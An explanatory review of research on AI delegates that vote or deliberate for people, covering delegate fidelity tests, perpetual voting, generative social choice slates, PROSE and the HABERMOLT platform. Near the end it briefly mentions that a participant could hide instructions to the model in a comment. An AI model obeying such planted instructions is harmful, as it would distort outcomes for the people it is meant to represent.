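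Whether a delegate passes also depends on the decision mechanism. Suppose the nurse's first choice is a closure that ends at eight, her second is no closure, and her third is a full closure. If her delegate gets the first choice right but swaps the other two, the result does not change when each person votes for one option. Under the Borda rule, which also gives points for lower places, the swap could help the option she likes least win. Jarrett and colleagues therefore measure a delegate by its worst result across a set of mechanisms and payoff functions. Using more than one payoff function also catches a delegate that replaces a mediocre outcome with an even chance of an excellent or a terrible one, which a single average could hide.

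The definition has a serious weakness when applied to one delegate in a large vote. In the town's vote of 45 to 55, no single vote changes the result, so a delegate that always voted against its principal would pass if the tester swapped it in alone. Each of the 11 delegates that misread a no-voter would also pass alone, although together they are enough to close the street. Testers should therefore replace many people at once. They also need to check individual answers, because the nurse has reason to object to a delegate that votes against her even if the result stays the same.

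### The DeepMind experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on records of 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine project. The discussions involved 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five.

The delegates wrote only the critiques of the machine's draft statements. They were versions of the Chinchilla language model with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with and without fine-tuning on other participants' critiques. Each received the question, the draft and the person's own opinion on that question, along with the opinions and critiques that person had written on other questions. These past writings improved the predictions much more than demographics did, and adding demographics to them made almost no difference.

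One participant supported a tax on great wealth but worried that the rich would leave if it was too severe. The fine-tuned 30B model's response supported the draft and included the same warning. The fine-tuned 1B model's response only praised the draft for capturing the nuances. Without fine-tuning, both models' responses expressed doubt that the tax was needed at all.

The researchers gave the delegates' critiques to the machine and compared its revised statement with the one it had produced from the real critiques. They replaced one person in the group in some tests and everyone in others. Critiques from the untuned models clearly changed the estimated payoffs of the people they replaced. Critiques from fine-tuned models caused little or no change, even when delegates replaced the whole group.

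A second comparison used PaLM 2, a large language model, to judge the revised statements. When delegates replaced one person, all four models did about equally well, and the weakest was 13% below the best possible score. When delegates replaced everyone, the gap for the weakest grew to 30%, and the fine-tuned 30B model did notably better than the others. Jarrett and colleagues think the machine hid the differences in the first case because it tends to disregard critiques that are unlike the rest, such as those from a bad delegate in a group of real people. The machine may also disregard critiques from a faithful delegate whose principal has an unusual opinion.

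The payoffs are weaker evidence than the word suggests, because no participant read the new statements. A 1B-parameter model estimated how much each person would agree with them, so the result shows only that this model's estimates differed little between statements that another model had produced. The calculation also left out the people who were not replaced by delegates, so it could not detect whether a delegate made the outcome worse for them.

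The delegates also had an easier job than the nurse's delegate would have, because each principal had already written an opinion on the question. The models are now several generations old, and a current one would surely write better critiques, but better critiques would not show whether the principals would accept the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues call for people to check the results. They say they intend such delegates for simulations that help design decision mechanisms, not as substitutes for accountable humans.

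### A delegate or an empty seat

So far the comparison has been with a vote in which everyone takes part, but in most real votes, the alternative to a delegate is that the person doesn't vote. An absent voter adds nothing to either side, while a delegate that is right with probability p adds, on average, a net 2p − 1 votes to its principal's side, or 0.6 of a vote if p is 80%. By this measure, any delegate that is right more than half the time is better for its principal than not voting.

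In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated absence in a group that makes a series of decisions, where a majority could win every time. Perpetual voting rules prevent this by giving more weight to people who have lost before. One such rule, Perpetual Consensus, gives everyone a starting weight of 1. After each round, it adds 1 to everyone's weight and subtracts weight from those who approved the winning option. If 10 of 20 voters approved it, each of those 10 loses 2.

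Absences distort these weights. Someone who misses five rounds has no weight deducted and comes back with a weight of 6, even if they would have liked all five results.

Each simulation had 50 rounds, in which 20 voters (a majority of 14 and a minority of 6) chose among five options. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each setting. The delegates were simple statistical models, not language models. Each learned from its principal's past votes how much the person cared about five features of an option, such as cost, and approved the options that scored above a threshold. Shah and colleagues compared full turnout, partial turnout and partial turnout with delegates, using these measures:

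- **Influence.** When an option wins, each voter who approved it gets 1 divided by the number who approved it, so five approvers get 0.2 each. The Gini index of the totals, here on a scale from 0 to 1, then shows how unequal they are.
- **Satisfaction.** The longest dry spell is the longest run of rounds in which a voter approved none of the winners. Quota compliance measures how often voters get about as many wins as the support for their views would justify.
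- **Change in the outcome.** Overlap is the share of rounds in which the result with delegates matches the result under either full or partial turnout.

Absence made influence more unequal and dry spells longer under Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule, Perpetual Quota. With delegates, both measures usually did not differ significantly from their levels under full turnout. They stayed fairly stable until the chance of missing a round passed 50%. Beyond that, people voted too rarely for the delegates to learn from them. Quota compliance was slightly lower with delegates than with full turnout under these two rules.

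Plain approval voting, in which the most approved option always wins, sometimes became fairer when people were absent. The majority of 14 always won when everyone was present, but the minority could win if enough of the majority were absent. With accurate delegates voting for the absent people, the majority would always win again. Fairness here depends mainly on the voting rule, and delegates only help the rule work as intended.

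The overlap measure is too generous because it counts a round as a match even when low turnout produces the wrong winner and the delegates choose the same one. The simulation also favoured the delegates. Its voters chose by weighing features and applying a threshold, exactly as the delegates assumed. Their preferences never changed, their absences were unrelated to their opinions, and the delegates had no default position. The results show that delegates can repair a perpetual voting rule if their errors are mostly random.

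Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used ballots from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents decided how to spend part of the city's budget by each dividing 10 points among at least 3 of 33 projects. The researchers used surveys to identify voters who might have been expected to abstain because they had low political engagement, low digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed these voters' ballots, replaced some of them with predictions from language models such as GPT-3.5, and compared the winning projects.

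On average, the predicted ballots reproduced only 5.7% of the preferences between pairs of projects in people's real ballots. The lists of winning projects matched much better, at about 70% under two proportional rules. One of these rules was the method of equal shares, which the city had used. It gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can pay for them together.

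Of 252 voters, 126 had low engagement. Under equal shares, predicting the votes of 94 of these low-engagement voters recovered up to 50% more of the agreement lost through their absence than predicting the votes of randomly chosen people did. Across the groups of likely abstainers, the predictions restored an average of 1.66 projects that had been wrongly eliminated because of absences and removed 1 that had been wrongly selected.

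These gains are smaller than they look, because the results of equal shares change little when voters are missing. Cheap projects need few supporters, and 84% of the winners stayed the same even when 80% of voters were missing, so the delegates could recover only part of a small loss. Everyone in the test had voted, so the researchers had no data from people who don't vote.

Whether delegates improve on leaving absent people's votes uncast depends on how those people differ from the people who vote. Suppose all 45 supporters of the closure vote, but 20 of its 55 opponents work nights and miss the meeting. The closure passes by 45 to 35. If delegates vote on behalf of the 20 and are right about 16 of them, the closure fails by 49 to 51, and the street stays open, as it would have if everyone had voted.

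Now suppose 60 of the 100 residents are absent and their opinions split like everyone else's. The 40 who come vote 18 to 22 against the closure, which is the right result. If the other 60 have delegates with the lopsided errors from the start of this section, the delegates add 32.25 yes votes on average. The closure then wins with an average of 50.25 votes, so in this case the decision would have been better without the delegates.

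To tell these cases apart, the council has to ask some of the absent people how they would have voted on this particular question. The answers can also correct the total, using a method described in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026):

corrected share = average of all predictions + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

If delegates in a town of 10,000 predict 53.75% support when the truth is 45%, their predictions for a random sample of 400 residents will be about 8.75 points too high, so the corrected figure will be about 45%. Its standard error, the typical size of the remaining chance error, is 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for a poll of the same 400 people without delegates. The poll would need nearly 800 people to be as precise.

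The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which residents the delegates misread, and a correction measured on parking charges may be wrong for the high street. If the delegates' count and the corrected figure fall on different sides of 50%, the council should ask the residents directly.

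## Drafting proposals that represent everyone in proportion

So far, the delegates have only answered a question the council wrote. The nurse would prefer a closure that ends at eight in the evening, but she can't vote for that if nobody has put it on the ballot. A delegate that can predict her rating of any proposal could help find such an option before the vote.

In *Generative Social Choice*, which first appeared in 2023, Fish, Gölz and colleagues used predictions of this kind to write a slate, a short list of statements chosen to represent the range of views in a group. They proved what their procedure guarantees if a language model answers certain queries perfectly, then measured how well a real model answers them. When a better model comes out, the proof still holds and researchers only need to repeat the measurements.

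### Two queries

Given a person i and a statement α, the discriminative query predicts uᵢ(α), the rating that person i would give to α. A delegate makes the same kind of prediction when it predicts a vote, except that here the statement may have been written only seconds earlier.

The generative query writes a statement for a group. It takes a group S and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible:

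GEN(S, r) = the α that maximises the r-th highest uᵢ(α) among the people in S

For a group of ten with r = 10, the query looks for the statement whose lowest rating is highest, which will often be a cautious one. With r = 1, the statement only has to please one person. To write a slate of k statements for n people, the procedure sets r to n/k, because each statement should represent an equal share of the population.

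### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues prove a guarantee called balanced justified representation. Under this guarantee, no group may be ignored if it is large enough to deserve a statement and its members can agree on one. With k statements for n people, a group is large enough if it has at least n/k members.

To test a slate, someone matches each person to one of its statements, with the same number of people per statement (or within one of it, if the numbers don't divide evenly). Call the statement matched to person i ω(i). The slate passes if there is a matching for which no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all of these conditions:

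- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

A group therefore has a justified complaint if every member rates their own statement below θ but would rate the same alternative statement at θ or higher. The alternative can be anything a person or model could write, which makes the guarantee strong but hard to check.

### Six people and two statements

Suppose six residents need a slate of two statements and rate each statement from 0 to 6. Statement A would keep the high street open and make parking cheaper. Statement B would close the street to cars until 8 p.m. Statement C says the high street should work for everyone, and statement D says the council should listen to residents.

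| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People 1–3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| People 4–6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Each statement has to represent three people, so r = 3. The third-highest rating is 6 for A, 5 for B, and 4 for C and D. The procedure picks A, matches it to the three people who rate it highest, and sets them aside. Among people 4–6, the third-highest rating is 1 for A, 5 for B, and 4 for C and D, so the procedure picks B.

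Nobody has a justified complaint about this slate. People 1–3 already have a statement they rate 6, the highest possible rating, so a complaint would have to come from people 4–6. But no statement gets a rating above 5 from all three of them.

The slate of C and D fails, even though everyone rates both statements at 4. People 1–3 make up half the population and would all do better with A. All three conditions hold when S is these three people, α is A and θ is 6. A slate of A and C also fails, because people 4–6 would all do better with B.

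The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement α at θ or higher. When the procedure begins the first round in which it sets aside any of them, the whole group remains, so the query could return α, whose r-th highest rating is at least θ. The statement it does return has an r-th highest rating at least as high, so everyone set aside in that round rates it at θ or higher. The group therefore has no justified complaint, because that would require every member to have reason to complain, and a member set aside in that round has none.

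The equal matching stops a minority from taking up too much of the slate. Suppose two residents want the street open, one wants it closed, and the slate has three places. If one statement supports opening and two support closure, everyone can find a statement they like. But each statement can be matched to only one person, so one of the residents who want the street open is matched to a closure statement and can object.

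The guarantee also favours specific statements over vague ones. Suppose two people each have a specific statement that they rate at 3 and the other person rates at 0, and both rate two vaguer statements at 2. Some other proportionality rules add up each person's ratings of the whole slate, so they would favour the vaguer pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation requires the specific pair because it is based on how well one statement represents each person.

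However, this guarantee doesn't cover some groups that would gain from a different statement. For example, if a new statement would raise one member's rating from 2 to 3 and another's from 5 to 6, no single θ separates their old ratings from their new ones. Fish and colleagues left such groups out because they found cases where no slate could satisfy all of them.

### When the model can't read everyone

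The first generative query must consider everyone's views, but a language model can only read a limited amount of text at once. An organiser might hope to avoid this limit by asking about many small groups instead.

In the worst case, asking the model about small groups doesn't produce a proportional slate, however many times the organiser asks. Suppose 100 people need five statements, so that each statement should represent 20 people, but the model can read about only 16 people at a time. Everyone would approve of one popular statement, but for every set of 16 people there is also a statement that only they would approve of. Whenever the organiser asks about 16 people, the model can return their own statement, because it suits them as well as the popular one. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people. That leaves at least 20 people who approve of the popular statement but of nothing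 on the slate, and they have a justified complaint because a group of 20 should get one of the five statements.

Larger queries can also fail unless a procedure makes an enormous number of them. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers an eighth of the population, a procedure may need at least (2/k) · e^(n/12k) queries to guarantee a fair slate of k statements for n people. For a town of 10,000 people and a slate of 20 statements, that is more than 10¹⁷ queries of 1,250 people each.

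These examples depend on very strange opinions, where any group of people, however mixed, has a statement that appeals to its members and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. For example, if residents' views lie on a line from "keep the street open" to "close it completely", and people like statements near their own position, no statement will appeal to people at both ends but not to those in the middle.

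The VC dimension, a measure from machine learning theory, makes this precise. It is the size of the largest group in which, for every subset, there is some statement and some rating such that exactly the people in that subset rate the statement at least that high. On the line, it is 2, because a statement can appeal to either of two people, to both or to neither, but with three people, no statement can appeal to the outer two without also appealing to the one in the middle. If opinions vary in three ways, such as on social issues, economic issues and religion, and people again prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 4.

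When the VC dimension is finite, a random sample can stand in for the population. In each round, the organiser draws a sample and asks the model to write a statement for those in it who are still waiting. The discriminative query then predicts how everyone still waiting in the whole population would rate that statement. The sample size needed is of the order

k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ))

where d is the VC dimension and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a country needs no larger a sample than a city.

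The required sample can still be large. For five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression comes to about 12,000 people, before multiplying by a constant. This is a worst-case bound, so much smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### How well GPT-4o answered the queries

Fish and colleagues tested both queries with GPT-4o, using an August 2024 survey of 100 Americans about abortion. Participants answered open questions, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated how well five example statements captured their view. The scale had seven points: very poorly (0), poorly, moderately, well (3), very well, excellently and exceptionally (6).

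The researchers tested the discriminative query by giving the model each participant's written answers and ratings of four statements, with reasons, and having it predict the participant's rating of a fifth. They repeated this with each statement held out in turn. The mean error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the model predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time, counting tied predictions as half right. The order matters more than the error, because the procedure would choose the same slate if every rating were stretched or shifted in the same way.

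When the researchers compared different people's ratings of the same statement, the model ordered 83.3% of the pairs correctly, so it was doing more than recognising popular statements. But the test was easier than predicting opinions on a new subject, because abortion divides people along familiar lines. Ratings of two of the five statements also had a correlation of 0.88, so a participant's rating of one strongly predicted their rating of the other.

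The generative query was harder because GPT-4o, when asked to find a group of likely allies and write a statement for them, had trouble finding the group. The researchers therefore separated the two tasks. The model rated how well each participant agreed with 50 points taken from the participants' answers, and a clustering program used these ratings to group people with similar views. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each cluster, with instructions to satisfy its least satisfied member as much as possible. The discriminative query scored the drafts, and the procedure kept the best one.

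The researchers compared the model's drafts with members' own statements in 1,000 random groups of four, scoring each text by the lowest rating GPT-4o predicted any member would give it. A single draft beat all four members' statements 61% of the time, compared with an expected 20% if it were no better than theirs. The best of four drafts won 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the ratings were predictions, the test can't show whether the participants would have agreed.

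Choosing among finished drafts also gives little control over how the model writes them. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes building fairness into the writing process by treating the choice of each word, or part of a word, as a group decision.

### The abortion pilot

The researchers then ran the whole procedure on the 100 participants' answers to produce five statements. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and asked it for five statements. A new sample of 100 Americans rated all ten.

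For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people in the new sample to each statement, choosing the matching with the highest average rating.

| | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Matched statement captures view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

With the full procedure, 84 of the 100 people felt that their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. They gave these ratings themselves, and their answers had not been used to create the slate. Three of the five statements supported broadly legal abortion, one opposed abortion in most cases, and one accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. The equal matching made the test harder to pass, because if three of the five had opposed abortion, many people would have been matched to a statement they disliked.

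But the matching used people's ratings of the finished statements. The result shows that the sample could be divided into five groups of 20 so that most people were well represented, though not that a model could have predicted who belonged in which group. The people in the new sample had no delegates, so the 84% doesn't measure how faithful a delegate would be to one person.

The more elaborate procedure's advantage over a single prompt was also small, at six people in one sample on one topic. This is weak evidence that the procedure is worth the extra effort, though its slate did at least as well as the single prompt's at every rating level.

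The pilot also could not prove that the slate satisfied balanced justified representation, since that would mean checking every possible statement. Fish and colleagues instead checked each slate against the five statements on the other. A justified complaint would have needed a group of 20 people, but the largest group with a common complaint had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. Both slates passed this limited check, but 20 people could still have shared a complaint based on a statement nobody wrote.

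For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants check the slate themselves by proposing their own statements and voting on these alongside it. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements gave a large enough group a justified complaint. In the high-street example, a resident who thought the slate had overlooked night workers could write a statement for them and see whether enough people preferred it.

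The ratings also measured how well a statement described someone's opinion, not whether they would accept it as policy. A person could feel exceptionally well represented by a statement in favour of banning abortion and still live under a law that allows it. A council can use a slate to learn what residents want, but it needs some other mechanism to choose between the statements.

### Paying for statements with words

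The three statements in favour of legal abortion were nearly identical. Giving this view that many statements was proportional, since about 60% of the first sample held it, but the repetition gave readers little new information. One longer statement for a large group and shorter ones for small groups would be more useful.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) represents people in proportion by dividing a slate's total of B words equally among the n people. Each person controls B/n words, so a statement of c words needs about c · n/B supporters to be included. If 100 residents have 200 words, each controls two, and a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. If 90 of the residents share one view and ten hold the opposite view, the majority's statements get 180 words and the minority's get 20.

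The procedure starts at the highest rating level. For each possible length, it has the model write a statement that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate at that level or higher. If a statement has enough supporters for its length, the procedure adds it to the slate and sets aside that many of them. When no statement has enough support, the procedure moves down to the next rating level. Nobody has to decide the number of statements in advance.

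### What survives when the model makes mistakes

The original proof assumes perfect answers, and a few errors can break the guarantee. Suppose in the six-person example the model wrongly predicts that person 4 would rate A at 6, and slightly underestimates how much person 3 likes A. The procedure then matches A to people 1, 2 and 4. Person 3 dislikes B, so the best statement for people 3, 5 and 6 is C or D. The slate no longer includes B, although half the residents would prefer it to anything else.

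Boehmer and colleagues describe the size of such errors with four numbers:

- **β** is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- **γ** is the share of possible supporters that the model's statement wins. If the best possible statement would have 50 supporters and γ is 0.8, the model's statement has at least 40.
- **δ** is how many points lower those supporters may rate the model's statement.
- **μ** allows for the model's habit of writing less than the word limit permits. With a limit of 40 words and μ = 0.75, the model only has to compete with the best statement of 30 words.

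A weaker guarantee provably holds despite these errors. A group can be ignored only if it is smaller than 1/(γμ) times the normal minimum size, or if at least one of its members would gain no more than 2β + δ points from the statement they all want. The error β counts twice because the model can underestimate how much people would like one statement and overestimate how much they like another.

Suppose ratings run from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.75. A group that would normally need 20 members needs 34, since 20/(0.8 × 0.75) is just over 33. The rating margin is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 points. The guarantee covers 34 people who all rate an alternative at 6 and their own statement at 1 or 2. It does not cover them if they rate their own statement at 3, or if there are only 30 of them.

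Real models may not meet even these conditions, because β is the largest error, not the average. GPT-4o's mean error in the abortion survey was 0.93, but some of its errors could have been much larger. On a scale from 1 to 6, a β of 2.5 would give a margin of at least five points, and the guarantee would protect nobody. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure using queries with these errors can guarantee a margin smaller than 2β + δ, and that a better procedure could reduce the required group size only slightly, mainly for short slates.

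They also ran simulations of 60 people with random opinions on five issues. Ratings could range from −7.5 to 12.5. The table shows how many of 100 simulated slates broke the exact guarantee. The full version of the procedure tries every length and extra rating levels, the fast version tries fewer, and the third version only adds statements that cover all five issues.

| Errors | Full version | Fast version | All issues only |
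|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 | 45 | 65 | 98 |
| β = δ = 2, γ = μ = 0.7 | 100 | 98 | 99 |

Even fairly small errors often broke the exact guarantee. But the violations were much milder than the theory allows, so a slate that doesn't meet the guarantee may still represent most groups reasonably well.

### Tests on reviews and a city's suggestions

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, which uses GPT-4o for both queries. It needs only some text from each person, while the abortion pilot relied on a detailed survey. The model tended to rate short, general statements highly, so PROSE lowers the score of statements that leave out details the person mentioned.

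The tests of PROSE used three sets of 80 online drug reviews, and suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, who had taken part in an online deliberation about improving the city. Each reviewer controlled two words and each resident controlled four. The tests compared PROSE with a single prompt with or without people's comments, a clustering program with one statement per cluster, and a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length.

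The table shows the mean rating, on a scale of 1 to 6, for one set of birth-control reviews and for Bowling Green. It also shows the share of 100 alternative statements that would have given some group a justified complaint.

| Method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: complaints | City: rating | City: complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 19% | 3.54 | 5% |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05 | 31% | 2.76 | 22% |
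| Clustering | 3.14 | 30% | 2.79 | 37% |
| Prompt with comments | 2.76 | 65% | 3.06 | 13% |
| Prompt without comments | 2.58 | 68% | 2.54 | 32% |

PROSE had the highest mean rating and the fewest complaints on all four datasets. On the obesity-drug reviews, two of its four advantages in mean rating could have been due to chance. By these ratings, its slates still did not meet the exact guarantee, which allows no justified complaints.

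GPT-4o, rather than reviewers or residents, produced all of these ratings, using a different and more expensive prompt from the one PROSE used. To check both prompts, the researchers looked at 51 Bowling Green participants who had voted for at least five comments by other people and against at least five. For 84% of them, each prompt gave higher average scores to the comments the person had supported than to those they had opposed. This test is fairly easy to pass because it averages over several comments and checks only which group scored higher.

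The two prompts' estimates of how large the difference was for each person were only weakly correlated (0.13). Boehmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluation was independent of PROSE. The weak correlation makes it less likely that the evaluation just reproduced PROSE's own estimates, but it is also a reason to doubt that both prompts measured the strength of people's preferences accurately.

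The slates have another problem. PROSE's 164-word slate for Bowling Green contained 19 statements, including six about traffic and three about internet access. One said only that the city "desperately needs better traffic solutions", which a council could not vote on as a policy.

The fragments result from the order in which the procedure works. A detailed statement about traffic may have many supporters, but not quite enough who give it the highest ratings. A shorter statement written for some of those people gets enough support and enters the slate first. Once the procedure has set them aside, too few people are left for the detailed statement to enter the slate, even at a lower rating level. Each person gets a statement that matches one of their main concerns, but the slate repeats itself and leaves out most of the detail.

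Creating these slates took 31 to 65 minutes and up to 25 million input tokens for no more than 80 people. A current model would probably write better statements than GPT-4o, but someone would still have to measure its errors, preferably by showing the slate to the people it is supposed to represent. Boehmer and colleagues say that their method should at most inform political decisions, partly because a participant could hide instructions to the model in a comment.

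The same mathematics could apply to a budget in dollars, with each statement replaced by a project that has a price, such as a crossing or a bus shelter. The generative query would have to design a project that many residents wanted and that cost no more than their share of the budget. GPT-4o could not do this, and an error in the price would matter much more than a few extra words in a statement.

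### Representing the delegates or the people

A town with thousands of delegates could also build a slate from some delegates' answers, without writing new statements for whole groups. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which simulated people to ask. The method is meant for an AI assistant that receives a contentious question, consults about ten simulated members of the public, and uses their views in its reply. The queries in generative social choice would require too many language-model calls to run while a user waits.

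Their method uses a small model to predict roughly where each simulated person's answer would lie on a map of possible views. It then picks people in proportion to the size of the groups on the map, and only those people's simulations write full answers. The simulated people can be a random sample of the population. For ten answers, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of five percentage points in group size, their formula gives a sample of about 3,000 for a town of 10,000 and only about 4,400 for a country of 10 million.

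The guarantee again depends on how faithful the simulations are. Kraiczy and colleagues represent views as directions and measure the difference between two views as an angle. If everyone in a large group is within an angle b of some answer, the method guarantees answers within b + 2a + 4e of at least one member's view. Here a is the largest gap between a person's real view and their simulation's answer, and e is the largest error in the low-compute predictions. With b = 20°, a = 15° and e = 5°, the guaranteed angle is 70°. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, that is a score of 0.34, compared with 0.94 if the simulations and predictions had no error.

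The researchers tested the method on simulations of 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests, and on simulated Reddit users giving personal advice. The method produced proportional selections more often than random choice or ordinary clustering, but less reliably as it chose more people. The tests treated each simulation's answer as the person's real view, so they measured how well the chosen answers represented the other simulations. If all the simulations leaned towards the model's default position, the selection could represent them proportionally and still misrepresent the public.

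### When the council needs one text

A slate can contain statements that contradict each other, but the council has to either close the high street or leave it open. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) adapts the approach to choosing a single statement. Its rule gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if more than 70% of the alternatives are ones that every member prefers to it. A small extra margin allows for sampling error.

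To find a statement that no group can block, their procedure has a model write a large batch of drafts. The procedure then picks people at random, one after another, and each removes the draft they like least until one is left. The number of drafts depends on the margin of error, not the size of the population. Delegates could do the removing if they can reliably tell which draft their principal would like least.

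For the six residents, this rule gives the opposite result from the slate. Suppose A, B, C and D each make up a quarter of the alternatives. People 1–3 are half the population, so they can block a statement if they all prefer more than half of the alternatives to it. They block B, and people 4–6 likewise block A. That leaves C and D, the two vague statements that together made an unfair slate.

The result also depends on which statements the model tends to write. If three quarters of the drafts were versions of B, people 4–6 could block A, C and D, but people 1–3 could no longer block B. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that voters must broadly accept the source of the drafts. If the town's model mostly wrote proposals for an evening reopening, that tendency could determine the outcome even if every delegate predicted its principal's preferences perfectly.

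## Running a deliberation among delegates and correcting them

When one model writes all the drafts, its tendencies can shape the outcome. Low and colleagues' public platform, HABERMOLT, has the delegates write the drafts instead. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, and 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions. The platform shows what happens to one person's opinion between the first interview and the group's final statement, and how often anyone corrects it along the way.

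### From interview to opinion

Suppose the nurse signs up and the high street is one of the topics. Her agent first chats with her. Its instructions are to keep messages to one to three sentences, ask one question at a time and avoid interrogating her. It saves what it considers important in its memory, a plain text document it uses in every later deliberation.

The choice of questions already affects what the agent learns. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation essay by two of the platform's builders, gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent who has just answered a question about children's mental health online will lean towards the ban, but will lean against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

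After the interview, the agent can act without the nurse. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The prompt requires a clear position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, and forbids "however" and other hedges. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say it has no clear position. The nurse can also send her agent into a particular deliberation, but it first interviews her about that topic. Some users connect their own outside agent, which may run on a different model.

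Low and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how alike the opinions within each deliberation were. The score is higher when two texts are closer in meaning.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the platform | 766 | 0.745 |
| Outside agent | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues classed nearly all of those agents' memories as substantial, but their threshold was only 200 characters, or two or three sentences. A memory that short may well contain nothing about the topic.

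Agents with longer memories, however, gave opinions slightly more similar to the other agents' opinions, with a correlation of +0.15 between memory length and similarity. This fits the earlier evidence that general information about a person does little to predict their view on a specific question.

The advantage of topic interviews rests on only 33 opinions, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similarity also doesn't measure fidelity, because people who agree with each other ought to have similar opinions.

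### Picking a winner

Each agent can read all the opinions in a deliberation. If it judges that an important position is missing, it can propose a candidate statement for the whole group. Every agent then ranks the candidates by how well they fit its user's views, and the platform picks a winner using the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

The method compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one always wins. Choosing a winner is harder when the pairwise results form a cycle. Suppose 100 delegates rank three statements: reopen the street at eight in the evening (E), close it completely (F), and keep it open (O).

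- E beats F by 70 to 30, a margin of 40.
- F beats O by 60 to 40, a margin of 20.
- O beats E by 55 to 45, a margin of 10.

The Schulze method also counts indirect wins. E loses to O directly, but E beats F and F beats O, which gives E a path to O. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on a related voting rule, defines the strength of a path as that of its weakest link. E's path to O has a strength of 20, while O's win over E has a strength of 10, so E ranks above O. E also ranks above F, by 40 to 10, and wins.

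Markus Schulze's *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that, under his method, moving a winning statement up someone's ranking cannot make it lose. People who correct rankings after the fact therefore cannot accidentally defeat the winner by moving it up.

HABERMOLT has no rounds, so new statements can arrive at any time. The platform places each new one in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider it, and recalculates the winner immediately. In a short list this placement could decide the result, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. Suppose three equal blocs rank three statements A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and a new statement D goes into second place in every ranking. D now beats each of the other three by two to one, so it wins before these delegates have compared it with anything. A council should wait until every delegate has ranked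 a new statement before announcing a result.

### Representative or actionable

Low and colleagues then tested whether this process produces good statements. They compared the platform's winning statements from ten deliberations with statements from nine other methods. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the statements.

To measure how representative a statement was, each judge read an agent's memory and opinion, then chose between the statement and a baseline that a model had written from all the opinions in a single step. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two texts. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, on a scale where 1 is a pure principle, 2 is a direction without specifics, and 4 is a commitment precise enough for an official to draft a regulation from. The table shows six of the ten methods.

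| Method | Preferred to baseline, GPT | Preferred to baseline, Claude | Actionable, GPT | Actionable, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single step, told to "be specific" | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Platform's Schulze winner | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting rule | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Model writes 15 varied candidates, agents rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
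| Most disagreeable candidate | 13% | 11% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between specificity and agreement, because a statement that names an actor and a deadline will not feel right to every agent. The GPT judge's scores support this, since it preferred the specific statement to the baseline in only 26% of its verdicts. But the Claude judge preferred it in 87%, only six points behind the platform's winner, and rated it far more actionable. With Claude as the only judge, the trade-off would almost disappear. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement, and no user rated the statements.

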